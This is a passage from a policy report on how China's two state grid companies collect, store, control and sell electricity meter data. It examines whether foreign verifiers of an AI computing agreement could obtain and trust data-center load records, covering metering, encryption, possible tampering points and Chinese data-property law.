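# State Grid Corporation of China and state control of electricity usage data

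## The grid companies and what a foreign verifier wants from them

State Grid Corporation of China and China Southern Power Grid are two central state-owned companies that run nearly all of mainland China's public electricity grid. They carry power from generators to homes, factories and data centers, meter each customer's use, collect payment and keep the readings. The Chinese power industry calls the accumulated readings power big data (*dianli da shuju*). The companies use the readings mainly for billing, but because a data center cannot run without electricity, its consumption history might also help an outsider check a Chinese promise about computing for artificial intelligence.

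### Origin and territory

Until 2002 one state company, the State Power Corporation, held most of China's grid and a large share of its power plants. A State Council reform plan broke it up that year. The plan moved the power plants to separate generating companies, kept transmission, distribution and retail sale together, and divided the grid between State Grid and Southern Grid. Southern Grid opened for business on 29 December 2002, according to its February 2025 bond prospectus (中国南方电网, 2025).

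Southern Grid serves five provincial-level regions: Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. State Grid counts the other 26 as its territory, though a separate company runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia. State Grid deals with its customers through 27 provincial companies (Hebei has two), and Southern Grid through five, plus one for the city of Shenzhen.

In Southern Grid's territory, customers above a certain voltage or capacity sign supply contracts with the city or provincial company, and smaller ones sign with the county company. A large data center in Guizhou would therefore normally contract with the city or provincial company, a few levels below the head office in Guangzhou.

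### Ownership and Party leadership

The central government owns all of State Grid. Southern Grid has four shareholders, all arms of the state. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the central government's stakes in its largest companies, owns 51 percent. Guangdong province owns 25.57 percent, the state insurer China Life 21.3 percent and Hainan province 2.13 percent.

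Southern Grid's shareholders agreed to give SASAC a majority only in December 2021 and completed the registration in February 2023. The stated aim was to align the shareholding with how the state already managed the company. Beijing ran Southern Grid before it held a majority, so the share register is a poor guide to where control comes from.

The Communist Party's place inside each company is a better guide. State Grid's chairman is also secretary of its Party group, the committee of senior Party members that leads the company, and its general manager is the deputy secretary. The company keeps a list of major decisions that the Party group must discuss before other decision-making bodies do. Inspectors from the Party's central discipline commission have a permanent office in the company. The company's social responsibility report for 2025, 国家电网's *社会责任报告2025* (2026), describes all this,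 as well as the practice of opening Party group meetings with Xi Jinping's latest instructions. SASAC grades the company every year on its business results, and State Grid lists a separate grade for its Party work.

Southern Grid has the same arrangement. When it issued its prospectus, its chairman was Party secretary, its general manager was a deputy secretary, and all four deputy general managers sat in the Party group. Five of the nine board members came from outside the company. Southern Grid also tells investors it is independent of its controlling shareholder in assets, staff, organization, finance and operations. That assurance matters to creditors worried that the owner will take the company's money, but it is a weak reason to expect managers to refuse an instruction from Beijing on a matter of state.

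Provincial grid companies answer to both State Grid and the provincial authorities. *电亮北疆 “绿”动未来* (张, 2026) praises State Grid's eastern Inner Mongolia company for carrying out the decisions of State Grid's Party group and of the region's Party committee and government. A request for one site's records could therefore meet an objection in the provincial capital as well as in Beijing.

### Size, and a misleading ratio

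| | State Grid | China Southern Power Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial-level regions | 26 | 5 |
| People supplied | over 1.1 billion | 272 million |
| Electricity sold | 6.54 trillion kWh (2025) | 1.348 trillion kWh (2023) |
| Peak load | 1.235 billion kW (2025) | 234 million kW (2023) |

China as a whole consumed 10.37 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2025, 5 percent more than the year before, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper, 中国信息报 (2026). Growth slowed slightly to 3.9 percent in the first nine months of 2026, when consumption was 8.07 trillion kWh, according to People's Daily Online's *China's investment in new-type power grids expected to exceed 5 trillion yuan* (2026).

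State Grid's sales equal 63 percent of national electricity consumption. The two numbers measure different things, so this percentage is not the company's market share or the fraction of Chinese electricity use that its meters record. Sales are the electricity the company delivered to paying customers. National consumption also includes power lost in lines and transformers on the way to the meter, and captive power, which a site generates for itself or receives directly from a dedicated plant. It also includes all electricity used in the five southern provinces and western Inner Mongolia, where State Grid has few or no customers.

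In 2023 Southern Grid sold 1.348 trillion kWh, or 85 percent of the 1.584 trillion consumed in its region. Losses and captive plants account for much of the remaining 15 percent. A rival grid does not explain it, because Southern Grid runs the region's main grid alone. The company warns bond investors that captive plants will multiply and cut into its market.

Zheng (2026), in *China Southern Power Grid's service area hits 1.7t kWh*, reported that electricity consumption in the five provinces passed 1.7 trillion kWh in 2025, up 5.4 percent. This figure measures consumption, not sales. If we subtract it from the national total, State Grid's sales are about three quarters of the remainder, which still includes western Inner Mongolia.

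China's grid companies keep their hold on usage data even though many customers now buy power from generators at a negotiated price in the new electricity markets. According to the prospectus, the grid company still delivers the electricity, settles the customer's bill and the generator's payment, and takes a regulated fee for the use of its lines. A data center that signs a contract with a wind farm through the market therefore stays in the grid company's accounts. State Grid reports 5.47 trillion kWh of market trades in its area in 2025. Its sales figure must already include most of that power, because the two added together would come to 12 trillion kWh, more than the whole country used.

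### Power, energy and the load profile

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, measured in kilowatts (kW). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours. A machine that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A reader can infer little about a site's power from a figure for its energy, or the reverse.

Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, for example, publishes both the city's annual electricity use and its peak load in a yearly report on power supply, *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). In 2025 the city used 208.9 billion kWh, an average of about 23.8 million kW over the year's 8,760 hours. But on its hottest days it drew 42.16 million kW, nearly 1.8 times the average. That summer peak can't be worked out from the annual total.

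The same thing happens at a single site. A data center that draws a steady 100,000 kW (100 megawatts) uses 876 million kWh a year. A factory that draws 200,000 kW for twelve hours a day and shuts down for the other twelve uses the same amount, so the two would look identical on an annual bill.

Interval data separates them. These are meter readings at short fixed intervals, such as every 15 minutes. To turn a reading into power, one divides the energy by the length of the interval:

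average power = energy used in the interval ÷ length of the interval

If the meter records 25,000 kWh in a quarter of an hour, the site drew an average of 25,000 ÷ 0.25 = 100,000 kW. A day has 96 such readings and a year has 35,040. Plotted in order, they form the site's load profile, the curve of its power use over time. The data center's profile would be nearly flat, while the factory's would step up and down. Changes within each 15-minute interval are averaged out, so a brief surge barely shows.

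### One site's record and a published total

A facility-level record is the consumption history of one identified site, while a published total combines many sites. Chinese authorities and the grid companies readily publish totals, some of them quite detailed. The national figure for 2025 is split into agriculture (149 billion kWh), industry and construction (6.64 trillion), services (1.99 trillion) and households (1.59 trillion). State Grid has also built a national platform that tracks electricity use by province and industry, with daily monitoring and monthly analysis.

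Some of these totals relate fairly closely to AI. According to Zheng, Southern Grid announced that electricity demand from internet data services, the category closest to data centers, rose 55.2 percent in its region in 2025. This figure is of little use for checking on a particular building, because either a few enormous new sites or hundreds of modest ones could have produced the increase. Without the starting level in kilowatt-hours, an outsider also cannot work out how much electricity the increase represents.

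China's electricity consumption is also so large that no statistician could find the steady 100,000 kW data center in the national total, or notice if it closed. The site uses less than one ten-thousandth of the country's electricity, and the growth in national consumption during 2025 alone would have supplied more than 500 like it.

So a verifier would need the facility-level record and would need to know which meter belongs to which site. Matching them can be difficult because Southern Grid's contract types include wholesale supply and supply that reaches the final user through another customer's connection. In either case, the grid company's record may end at the intermediary's meter and not identify the data center as part of the load behind it.

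### The foreign verifier

A foreign verifier is a foreign government, an international body or an appointed third party, such as an auditing firm, that checks whether a state or firm keeps a commitment. Suppose that China and other countries agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI systems, or to declare every data center above a certain size. The verifier would check that declared sites run as their owners describe and look for sites that nobody declared. Electricity records could help with both, because large numbers of AI chips draw a great deal of power, and grid companies measure that power for commercial reasons unrelated to the agreement. The records also show past use, which an inspector can't observe during a visit. For a declared site, the verifier would want interval data over months or years, along with the address and contracted capacity. To search for undeclared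 sites, it would need a list of every large customer in a region, including those with no connection to AI, which is a much more intrusive request.

In China, either request goes to the same custodian, which stores the records and decides who sees them, whatever the law says about ownership. For nearly the whole mainland, that custodian is one of two companies owned by the state under inspection, and their top managers also lead the ruling party's committees inside them. This could simplify access, because one decision in Beijing could open the records of 31 provincial-level regions, apart from western Inner Mongolia, whereas in a country with hundreds of independent utilities a verifier might have to negotiate with each. But Beijing could also withhold the records or have them edited before release. A private utility that falsified a record at the government's request might have customers,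 shareholders or courts to fear, but State Grid's only shareholder is that government. For a foreign verifier, obtaining and trusting the evidence is therefore harder than establishing that it exists, because the company holding it belongs to the state being checked.

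## How a meter reading reaches the central database

A meter reading passes through one or more local devices and then over a radio, mobile or cable link to the grid company's central database. The company then copies it into its billing system and larger data platforms. A reading can go missing or change at each of these steps, and the company runs nearly all of them.

State Grid launched the project in 2008 and started building in 2010. It wanted to connect every customer, collect every reading automatically and let customers pay in advance. *Research on the Development of Provincial Power Grid Electricity Consumption Information Collection Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024), co-written by a State Grid employee in Shandong, describes the early years. Jiangsu's provincial company finished first, in 2014, and Shandong's followed in June 2015. State Grid expected the rest to finish by 2016.

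### From a household meter to the province

A meter keeps a running total of the energy that has passed through it, as a car's odometer does for distance. The energy used in a quarter of an hour is the difference between the totals at the start and end of that period.

In a block of flats, the meters are usually mounted together in a box. A data cable runs from each one to a collector, a small device that gathers the readings for the whole box. The collector sends them by short-range radio or over the power line, which can carry a data signal on top of the current, to a concentrator. The concentrator covers a wider group of customers, often everyone on the same local transformer. It sends their readings over the mobile phone network to the master station, the grid company's central system for receiving, checking and storing them. If a home has no shared meter box, its readings can go straight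 to the concentrator.

*Development of Power User IoT Network Based on State Grid's "Ubiquitous Connection" Smart Meters* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024), a second paper by the same two engineers, describes this chain. The paper is a proposal from about 2019 for better household meters, but it builds on standards State Grid already had. One from 2007 sets out how a meter formats its data, and another from 2013 governs the exchange between local terminals and the master station.

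Jiangsu's system had about 1.03 million concentrators for 35 million customers, or one for every 34 customers. The company mostly ran data cables to the meters in cities and sent the signal through the power lines in the countryside. Power-line communication is cheap to install but unreliable. Walls and other obstacles weaken short-range radio, and mobile networks have dead spots and become congested in emergencies.

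A failed transmission doesn't necessarily leave consumption unrecorded, because the meter keeps counting. If a meter sends readings at noon and 6 p.m. but none in between, the company can still calculate the total consumption for those six hours, but it can't tell how the load varied unless the meter or terminal stored the intermediate readings and sends them later.

Technicians can also connect to a meter, collector or concentrator on site with a handheld device, without going through the master station. Jiangsu used such devices as a backup for sending commands directly to meters.

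### The large high-voltage customer

Readings from a large data center skip most of this chain. The center takes electricity at high voltage through its own transformers, and the grid company gives it a terminal that communicates directly with the master station. Jiangsu had about 224,000 of these terminals, which it called load-control terminals because they also let the company limit or cut a customer's supply. Three quarters of them used a private radio network at 230 megahertz, and the rest the mobile network. According to Zhang and Zhang, the company chose private radio to meet the safety requirements for load control. But a base station reaches only about 30 kilometers, tall buildings block the signal, and the network can hold only a limited number of terminals.

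State Grid's 2013 specification for the collection system covers energy, alternating-current measurements (such as voltage, current and power), the state of the equipment, breaches of power-quality limits and a log of events. The company can also use the interval data to calculate maximum demand, the highest average power in any interval of the billing period.

These quantities constrain one another. In a three-phase supply, the normal arrangement for a large site,

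power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

where the power factor is the share of the current's apparent power that does useful work, and is close to 1 in a well-run data center. A site that takes 525 amperes at 110 kilovolts with a power factor of 1 draws about 100,000 kW. Someone who lowered the energy readings and left the current alone would produce a record that contradicts itself.

No ordinary meter could survive a direct connection to a 110-kilovolt line. Instrument transformers therefore scale the voltage and current down by fixed ratios, and the company multiplies the meter's readings back up. Suppose the voltage ratio is 110,000 to 100 and the current ratio is 600 to 5. The multiplier is then

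1,100 × 120 = 132,000

When the site uses 25,000 kWh in a quarter of an hour, the meter counts only about 0.19 kWh. The recorded consumption is the meter's count multiplied by 132,000, a number kept in the customer's file. If somebody changed that number to 66,000, the site's recorded consumption would halve, even though the meter was accurate and every message arrived intact.

Data centers commonly take power from two or more lines so they can keep running if one fails. Each line needs its own meter, and the site's load profile is the sum of the meters' readings at each moment. To calculate it correctly, the company needs to know every meter that belongs to the site and keep their clocks synchronized. The master station has a function for synchronizing them.

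A line from a dedicated power plant complicates the sum further. One data center in Ulanqab, in western Inner Mongolia, began receiving power from its own renewable project in July 2025, China Energy News reported. At full capacity the project should generate 848 million kWh a year, nearly as much as a data center drawing a steady 100,000 kW would use. A meter on the site's public grid connection would not record power arriving over the dedicated line. Ulanqab is also in the territory of the separate Inner Mongolian grid company, so neither State Grid nor Southern Grid would keep the site's record.

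In its 2015 targets, State Grid gave priority to large customers. It aimed to connect every customer that had its own transformer and to collect 99 percent of their data on an average day, compared with 98.5 percent for urban areas. At 99 percent, a typical large site would still be missing the equivalent of three or four days of data a year, so a verifier should expect some gaps even in a record that no one has falsified.

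### The master station

Each province has its own master station. Jiangsu's had 30 servers for communicating with terminals, with enough spare capacity to keep working if three failed at once. It also had a handful of machines for storing and processing the data, firewalls, and eight encryption machines. The station carried out 128 million collection tasks a day in a nine-hour window, or almost 4,000 a second, and could collect data from all its customers within six hours.

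A terminal logs in to the station when it starts up and reports its asset number, network address, SIM card number and location. This information is among the more useful in the system for a verifier, because it ties the terminal to a place without relying on the address in the customer's contract. The station also searches for new meters, raises an alarm when the list of meters changes and adjusts its settings after a technician replaces a meter.

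The station checks all incoming data and sets invalid readings aside for analysis. Staff need this function because faulty equipment produces impossible numbers, but it also gives the company routine reasons to mark readings as wrong. A verifier would therefore want to see the rejected readings as well as the accepted ones.

Southern Grid calls its equivalent system the metering automation system. By May 2025, version 3.0 was running in Guangdong on cloud computing equipment and software that the company describes as entirely Chinese-made, with ten times the computing power of the previous version.

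In Yunnan, Southern Grid has been trying to move some data processing out of the central system. Yunnan Grid put one such project forward for a provincial science prize in 2025. In this project, small computers near the local transformers calculate a customer's bill as soon as the readings arrive and immediately check it against other parties' figures. They record the results on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The project also adapted homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

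The ledger could make it harder to alter records unnoticed, but only if somebody outside the company keeps a copy. A company that ran every computer on the network could rewrite the whole chain and present the new version as the original. The ledger also begins with the reading the local computer received, so it would preserve any false reading from a tampered meter.

### How many meters, and how often they report

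China had 783 million electricity customers in 2025, most of them households, according to a National Energy Administration report that China Energy News summarized in July 2026. The two grid companies serve nearly all of them. State Grid had about 470 million customers around 2019. Households made up 86 percent, and the remaining 66 million or so included shops, offices, farms and factories.

Some housing compounds buy electricity as a single customer and resell it to their residents. In 2025 the grid companies took over direct supply in 17,000 such compounds with 7.8 million customers, so the number of customers with a direct account is still growing even apart from new construction.

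China had more than 650 million smart meters at the end of 2022. State Grid is partway through replacing its older ones. It sought bids for 66.74 million meters in 2021 and 89.33 million in 2024, and by the end of 2024 it had sought bids for about 320 million meters of its 2020 design. Meters of different generations are therefore in use at the same time, and two customers in the same province may have meters with different capabilities.

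State Grid's standard is one reading every 15 minutes, or 96 a day from each customer. At that rate, the approximately 22 million customers in Zhejiang province produce about 2.1 billion readings a day, and all 783 million customers in the country would produce 75 billion.

A standard doesn't prove that all those readings reach a central database. Jiangsu's 128 million daily tasks came to fewer than four per customer, while 15-minute data for everyone would have meant 3.4 billion readings a day. Either each task fetched a batch of stored readings, or the system collected only a few daily values from most households. A large site's readings are more likely to all reach the database, because the company needs the site's load profile for billing and grid management, and there are few enough large sites that collecting their data is easy.

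A meter can record readings more often than it sends them. It can store 96 readings and send them all in one message at night. These readings are as good as a live feed for reconstructing last year's load profile, but they arrive too late for spotting a change within the hour.

Southern Grid's documented minute-level network collects data from more than 800,000 small solar installations and 16,000 other green generators in its five provinces. If the company read a data center's meter every minute, it would have 525,600 readings a year instead of the 35,040 that 15-minute readings produce. The network shows that Southern Grid can handle minute-level data from hundreds of thousands of sites, but it doesn't show that the company does this for data centers.

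Storage costs are a poor reason to delete old records of large customers. Twelve measurements per interval, at eight bytes each, take up about 3.4 megabytes per site per year, roughly the size of a phone photo. Even for all of Zhejiang, the energy readings would take up only about 6 terabytes a year, excluding times, customer numbers and backup copies. A company that deleted its large customers' load profiles after a year or two would be doing so as a matter of policy, and an agreement could include a longer retention period.

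### From the province to the big data center

The master station passes its readings on to other provincial systems. In Zhang and Zhang's network design, these include the marketing system, which calculates bills; the distribution management system, which handles outages and local operations; and a provincial data platform, which combines readings with information from elsewhere in the company. A data center's consumption for a single quarter-hour can therefore end up in several databases used by different departments.

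State Grid's big data center is at head office, within the Information and Communication Center, which the company reorganized in 2025. According to State Grid's 2025 report, it is separate from the marketing department, which looks after customers, and the digital department, which oversees computing. Southern Grid also has a big data center, which it uses for its minute-level data on green power. The companies use these centers to prepare power big data for analysis and for products they sell.

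State Grid's national platform tracks electricity use by province and industry. The company says it is the first to do so for the whole country, with reviews every day, every ten days and every month. Producing the figures requires assigning each customer to an industry and adding up the readings. The industry comes from the customer's file, so if the company had filed a data center under manufacturing, the center's electricity use would be counted as manufacturing.

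It is unclear from the platform alone whether head office holds every site's load profile. Each province could add up its own customers' electricity use and send only the totals to Beijing, which would be enough to produce a daily figure by industry. The provincial company is therefore the most likely to have a facility-level record, even if head office has to approve its release.

The daily figures make one kind of tampering harder to hide. If an official cuts a large site's record for a day after the province has reported that day's consumption, the site records no longer add up to the published or internal total. For a 100,000 kW site, the gap is 2.4 million kWh a day. That is too small to notice in a large province's total, but it might stand out in the figure for one province's internet data services.

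In 2025 State Grid also ran continuous automated audits of itself on 182 topics, and its head office, provincial and city staff jointly inspected customer service. These controls may well catch a clerk who alters a friend's bill, but they offer less protection against a change that senior managers want, because the auditors answer to the same leadership.

### Who tests the meters and who holds the keys

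Southern Grid tests its own meters in automated laboratories in all five of its provinces, which together can test 28 million meters a year. The largest, in the Guangdong city of Qingyuan, is specially authorized by the provincial metrology authorities, the officials responsible for accurate measurement. Robots put each meter on a test line, where it has to withstand several thousand volts, respond to a current of a few thousandths of an ampere and measure accurately at dozens of loads. The laboratory's system also continuously checks the reference equipment it compares the meters against. Southern Grid says the government supervises all of this.

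The arrangement protects households well against random errors, but it gives a foreign verifier less protection because the company that sells the electricity also certifies the meter, and the government being inspected supervises the test. A test before installation also gives little evidence of what happens to the meter afterwards. Some of Southern Grid's newer meters use an operating system called Dianhong and can run additional apps, including one in Guangzhou that detects current leaks. Whoever can install software on a meter might be able to change the values it sends, unless the manufacturer has isolated the measuring part from the rest.

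Encryption protects readings on their way to the master station. Jiangsu had eight dedicated encryption machines for this work. Such machines typically store secret keys and use them to encrypt, decrypt and check messages. State Grid also has its own chip company, Beijing Smart-Chip Microelectronics, which gives it the in-house expertise to control the hardware that protects keys at the meter end.

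How much cryptographic protection helps an outsider depends on the type of key. China's national encryption standards include both main types. With SM4, the sender and receiver share one secret key. A meter can use the key to attach a code to its reading, and the master station can check the code to confirm that the reading came from the meter. But the master station has the same key, so its operator could write any reading and attach a valid code. A valid code therefore doesn't prove to anyone outside the company that the reading came from the meter.

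SM2 uses a pair of keys. A meter could sign each reading with a private key that never leaves its chip, and anybody with the matching public key could check the signature. The grid company couldn't forge a signed reading unless it had copied the private key when the chip was made or could feed false measurements to the meter. Someone checking the database later would benefit only if the company had kept the signature with the reading. If the master station checks the signature and then stores only the number, the database entry is as easy to edit as any other.

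### Where a reading could be changed

The later someone changes a reading, the more copies of the original may exist elsewhere. An official who edits one database might overlook the copies in the billing system, the provincial data platform or the meter's own memory. A change made before the meter takes the reading leaves no conflicting copies, because every database receives the same false reading.

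The running total also makes small edits easy to notice. For example, a site with a steady draw of 100,000 kW might have true totals of 1,000,000, 1,025,000 and 1,050,000 kWh at three consecutive readings. If somebody lowers only the middle total to 1,015,000, the site appears to draw 60,000 kW in the first interval and 140,000 kW in the second. To hide consumption permanently, they would have to lower every later total too, and the meter's display would still show the true total. Changing the multiplier avoids this problem because it scales the whole record without altering the meter.

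The grid company also meters electricity at its substations and compares what it sends out with what customers' meters record, partly to find theft. If a data center on its own line draws 100,000 kW but is recorded as drawing 80,000 kW, a fifth of the electricity appears to be lost along the line. Hiding the gap would also require altering the substation's record, which the same company keeps.

| Where | What could change | Who controls it |
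|---|---|---|
| Wiring ahead of the meter | Some equipment draws power from another line or another customer's supply | The site's owner; the grid company approves and inspects connections |
| Instrument transformers | A different ratio makes the meter count too little or too much | The grid company's local staff; the site's owner may have physical access |
| Meter | Faulty calibration or altered software | The manufacturer, the grid company's test laboratory and anyone it allows to install software |
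| Collector, concentrator or terminal | Stored readings, clock or settings | The grid company's local staff, including those with handheld devices |
| Communication link | Messages fail to arrive; changing their content unnoticed requires the keys | The grid company on private radio, a state-owned operator on the mobile network |
| Master station | Readings deleted, replaced or marked invalid | The provincial grid company |
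| Customer's file | Multiplier, address, industry or list of meters | The provincial grid company's marketing staff |
| Billing system and provincial data platform | Copies of the readings and calculations based on them | The provincial grid company |
| Big data center and national platform | Company-wide copies and totals | Head office |
| File prepared for an outsider | Any value, while the internal databases stay correct | The office that prepares the file and whoever instructs it |

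## Who has rights in the data and how it is sold

State Grid and Southern Grid keep the readings in their own databases, but Chinese policy doesn't give the readings a single owner. It divides the rights in data into parts, and more than one party can hold the same right in the same record. The grid companies rely on these rights to sell reports and analyses of their customers' electricity use.

### What the state owns

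The state owns the grid companies, but a shareholder doesn't directly own a company's property. State Grid's trucks, for example, belong to State Grid, and the state controls them by controlling the company. If meter readings were the same kind of property, they would belong to the company too.

Data fits poorly into ordinary property law because a company can copy a database at almost no cost and keep using the original, whereas only one driver can use a truck at a time. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, gave this as a reason for new rules in an interview with 潘 (2022), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua.

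The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued those rules in December 2022 in a document translated as *Constructing a Basic System for Data* (2022). Chinese officials and lawyers call it Data Twenty. It calls for separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it, rather than a single owner.

Data Twenty is a policy document, not a statute. The legal scholar Ning Yuan (2023), in *从数据生产到数据流通*, reads the split as a way to get data moving between companies, which leaves open who has which legal right. The Civil Code doesn't settle this either, because its one article on data defers to other laws. A Digital Economy Promotion Law might settle it, but according to 王 (2026), in *《2026年数字经济发展工作要点》印发*, the data agency's 2026 work plan still treated that law as a bill in preparation.

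The most detailed rules so far are trial guidelines for registering data property. The National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, published them on 4 July 2026, according to MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026). The guidelines, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), define the three rights as follows:

- The right to hold data is the right to keep lawfully obtained data, or to have someone else keep it.
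- The right to use data is the right to process, combine or analyze it, either to improve one's own business or to create new data.
- The right to operate data is the right to supply it to others, free or for payment. The holder can transfer it, license it, invest it in a company or pledge it as security.

Each right is independent of the others, and more than one party can have the same right in the same data. For example, State Grid and a data center can both have the right to hold the data center's load profile.

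Registration is voluntary, generally lasts up to five years and can be renewed. A certificate can serve as evidence in a dispute, in a sale or when a company puts data on its balance sheet. It doesn't create a new enforceable right, as China IP Law Update's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) observed of the April draft. A grid company that doesn't register its data still has the readings on its servers and decides who sees them.

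The guidelines also require a registrar to refuse any application that could endanger national security or the public interest, and to record any temporary controls that officials have imposed for those reasons. These provisions apply equally to a private company's data and State Grid's.

Neither Data Twenty nor the guidelines make meter readings state property. The state has power over the readings because it owns and leads the companies that store them and has general power to regulate data. This may give the government more freedom than formal ownership would, since it could instruct a company to release or withhold a record without first settling who owns the record.

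### Whether the readings are public data

Chinese policy defines public data as data that government bodies and public-service providers gather in their public work. Data Twenty includes data that enterprises generate while providing public services. *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见* (2024), issued by the General Offices of the Central Committee and the State Council, uses the same definition and calls such data an important basic strategic resource of the nation. This description gives no one a property right, although it sounds like a claim of ownership.

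Electricity supply is a public service, so the definition appears to cover meter readings. The Japan External Trade Organization's survey of Chinese data policy, *中国のビッグデータ利活用に関する動向* (JETRO, 2026), lists electricity alongside water, gas, public transport and hospitals as sources of public-service data.

The more practical rules, however, treat grid companies differently from government departments. Trial rules from January 2025, *公共数据资源授权运营实施规范（试行）*, let authorities hand public data to an approved operator, which develops products from it for the market. These rules cover data held by local governments and national industry regulators, and a grid company is neither of these.

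Article 15 of the registration guidelines comes closest to settling who has rights in the data. Nobody may register property rights in data that Party and government bodies collect in their official duties or have a company collect for them. But companies that supply water, gas, heat, electricity or public transport may register rights in the data they produce in serving the public, unless other rules provide otherwise. The whole article deals with public data, so the drafters evidently thought a utility could have property rights in public data.

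The exception for other rules matters because provinces have their own data rules. Zhejiang has had public data regulations since 2022, Shanghai adopted detailed rules on opening public data later that year, and Beijing issued a policy in August 2025. A grid company's rights in a data center's record could therefore depend partly on the province.

Authorities publish some public data without conditions and release some only to approved applicants. Beijing's policy repeats a principle from Data Twenty that raw data should stay with its holder and outsiders should be able to use it without seeing it. In practice, a company shares the result of a calculation and keeps the readings. The public data label therefore encourages the grid companies to produce statistics and analysis, but it gives a verifier no right to one site's load profile.

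### Households, companies and consent

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021. It covers information about identifiable people, including household meter readings. Before passing such information to another organization, a company must normally tell the person the recipient's name and purpose and obtain their separate consent. Data Twenty also bars companies from relying on blanket authorization or forcing people to agree.

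*Key Technologies and Research Prospects of Smart Meter Data Sharing* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by staff of State Grid's Shanghai company, lists the law first among three obstacles to sharing customers' data. The other two are competition between companies that hold data and the lack of a common system for exchanging it.

Because the law protects people rather than companies, the load profile of a company's data center is personal information only if it also reveals something about an identifiable person, which is unlikely for a building full of servers. It is harder to determine whether the load profile of a shop or workshop that one person runs under their own name is personal information.

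A company can still object on other grounds. Its supply contract may limit what the grid company does with the data, and a load profile could reveal trade secrets, such as when a new server hall came into use or how often the site breaks down. Data Twenty requires trade secrets to be protected before data can be traded. But a trade secret claim depends on the facts of each case, and a company has to know about the disclosure before it can complain. The records a verifier of an AI agreement would most want therefore have weaker privacy protection than household records.

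### A customer's right to its own record

Customers have some claim to the data they generate. The CCP Central Committee and State Council called for guarantees that the sources of data can obtain, copy and transfer it. The Personal Information Protection Law already gives household customers a right to see and copy their own information.

For companies, the best basis for claiming rights in their electricity data is Article 21 of the registration guidelines. Under that article, a party that authorizes someone else by contract to collect data generated by its activities has a right to obtain that data, and can then register all three property rights in what it receives. A data center's electricity use generates its meter readings, and the data center has a contract with the grid company.

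It is less clear that an ordinary supply contract authorizes the grid company to collect data on the customer's behalf. The grid company could reply that it reads the meter for its own purposes, to bill the customer and run the network. The same article lets a company register data that it lawfully collects in its own business. Both could have a valid claim, since the guidelines let several parties hold the same right. The customer would have all the rights only if the grid company were processing the data purely as the customer's agent, because an agent normally can't register any.

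Even a customer with a clear right to the data might receive little of it, because the guidelines set no minimum interval, format, length of history or deadline for handing it over. A grid company that supplied 12 monthly totals might argue that it had complied. A verifier would want the year's 35,040 quarter-hour readings, the multiplier and any readings that the master station rejected, so an agreement would have to list these items.

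An agreement could use this right by requiring each declared data center to request its record and pass it on to the verifier. This would avoid most arguments about consent and trade secrets, though the operator would still have to satisfy the export rules. It would not help find undeclared sites, whose owners would have no reason to request their records. The verifier would also want the record to come directly from the grid company, because an operator could alter it.

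An applicant to the registration system may lodge a digital fingerprint of the data, and the registrar must keep registration files for at least 20 years. A data center that registered its load profile every year would leave dated evidence outside the grid company's control. But the National Data Administration selects the registrar, so the evidence would protect better against a dishonest operator or grid company than against a dishonest government.

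A customer's history may also become harder to collect in one place. Zhou and colleagues expect that, as China opens its retail electricity market further, retailers will hold the records of the customers they serve. A data center that changed retailers twice could then have its history split among three companies' databases. For now, the grid company's control of metering and billing limits this problem.

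### Where Chinese legal scholars disagree

Zhang Xinbao (2023), a law professor at Renmin University, argues in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* that data property is a third kind of property right, alongside rights in physical things and intellectual property, and that it is enforceable against everyone. Zhang would give companies property rights in the data they hold. For personal data, individuals would keep their personal rights, while the economic value would go to the company that processed the data. This theory would favor a grid company, giving it a property right in a data center's readings and even in a household's, subject to the household's privacy.

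Ning would give initial control of data to whoever produces it, so the outcome depends on what counts as production. The data center uses the electricity, but the grid company installs the meter, reads it and stores the readings. Ning wants to separate producing data from producing the other things that go into it, to avoid having too many controllers. On that view the grid company probably has the stronger claim, because running servers produces computation and heat, and only metering turns the electricity use into data. Others could still gain a right to use the readings by agreement, or because the law grants one to protect a particular interest. A treaty obligation written into Chinese law might be such a case, though Ning doesn't discuss treaties.

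In *数据分层确权的法理构造* (2025), Shi Jianzhong of the China University of Political Science and Law gives more weight to the party that the data describes. Shi distinguishes this party from those who control or process the data, and would protect both, with rights of different strength. A data center would then have a legal interest in its load profile even if it played no part in metering. Shi also argues that the present system's vagueness holds back the data market, because companies hesitate to supply data when they can't tell what rights they have.

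The disagreement matters most if the data center's operator and the grid company want different things. Shi's approach gives the operator the better argument if it wants to give its record to a verifier and the grid company refuses. If the grid company is willing to share the record but the operator objects, Zhang's approach favors the grid company. No theory would help either of them much against an instruction from the central government.

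Some provinces have adopted a separate scheme that treats certain data as intellectual property. Zhejiang had received more than 80,000 applications and issued over 31,000 certificates by April 2026, according to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026). The scheme requires intellectual effort in organizing the data, beyond assembling it. A list of raw meter readings would probably not qualify, but a credit score calculated from them might.

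### What the grid companies sell

Data Twenty tells officials to be cautious about trade in raw data. The grid companies' known products are consistent with this guidance, since buyers receive an analysis or a data service suited to a particular purpose. Zhou and colleagues describe several sales.

The clearest example is a product from State Grid's Shanghai company called *Qiye dian zhi hui*, roughly "smart electricity portrait of a company". The company listed it on the Shanghai Data Exchange on the exchange's opening day, 25 November 2021, and agreed to sell it to the Shanghai branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). The product draws on how a firm uses electricity, how much it uses and whether it pays its bills. The bank receives assessment reports, which it can use to help decide on credit and to detect loan fraud.

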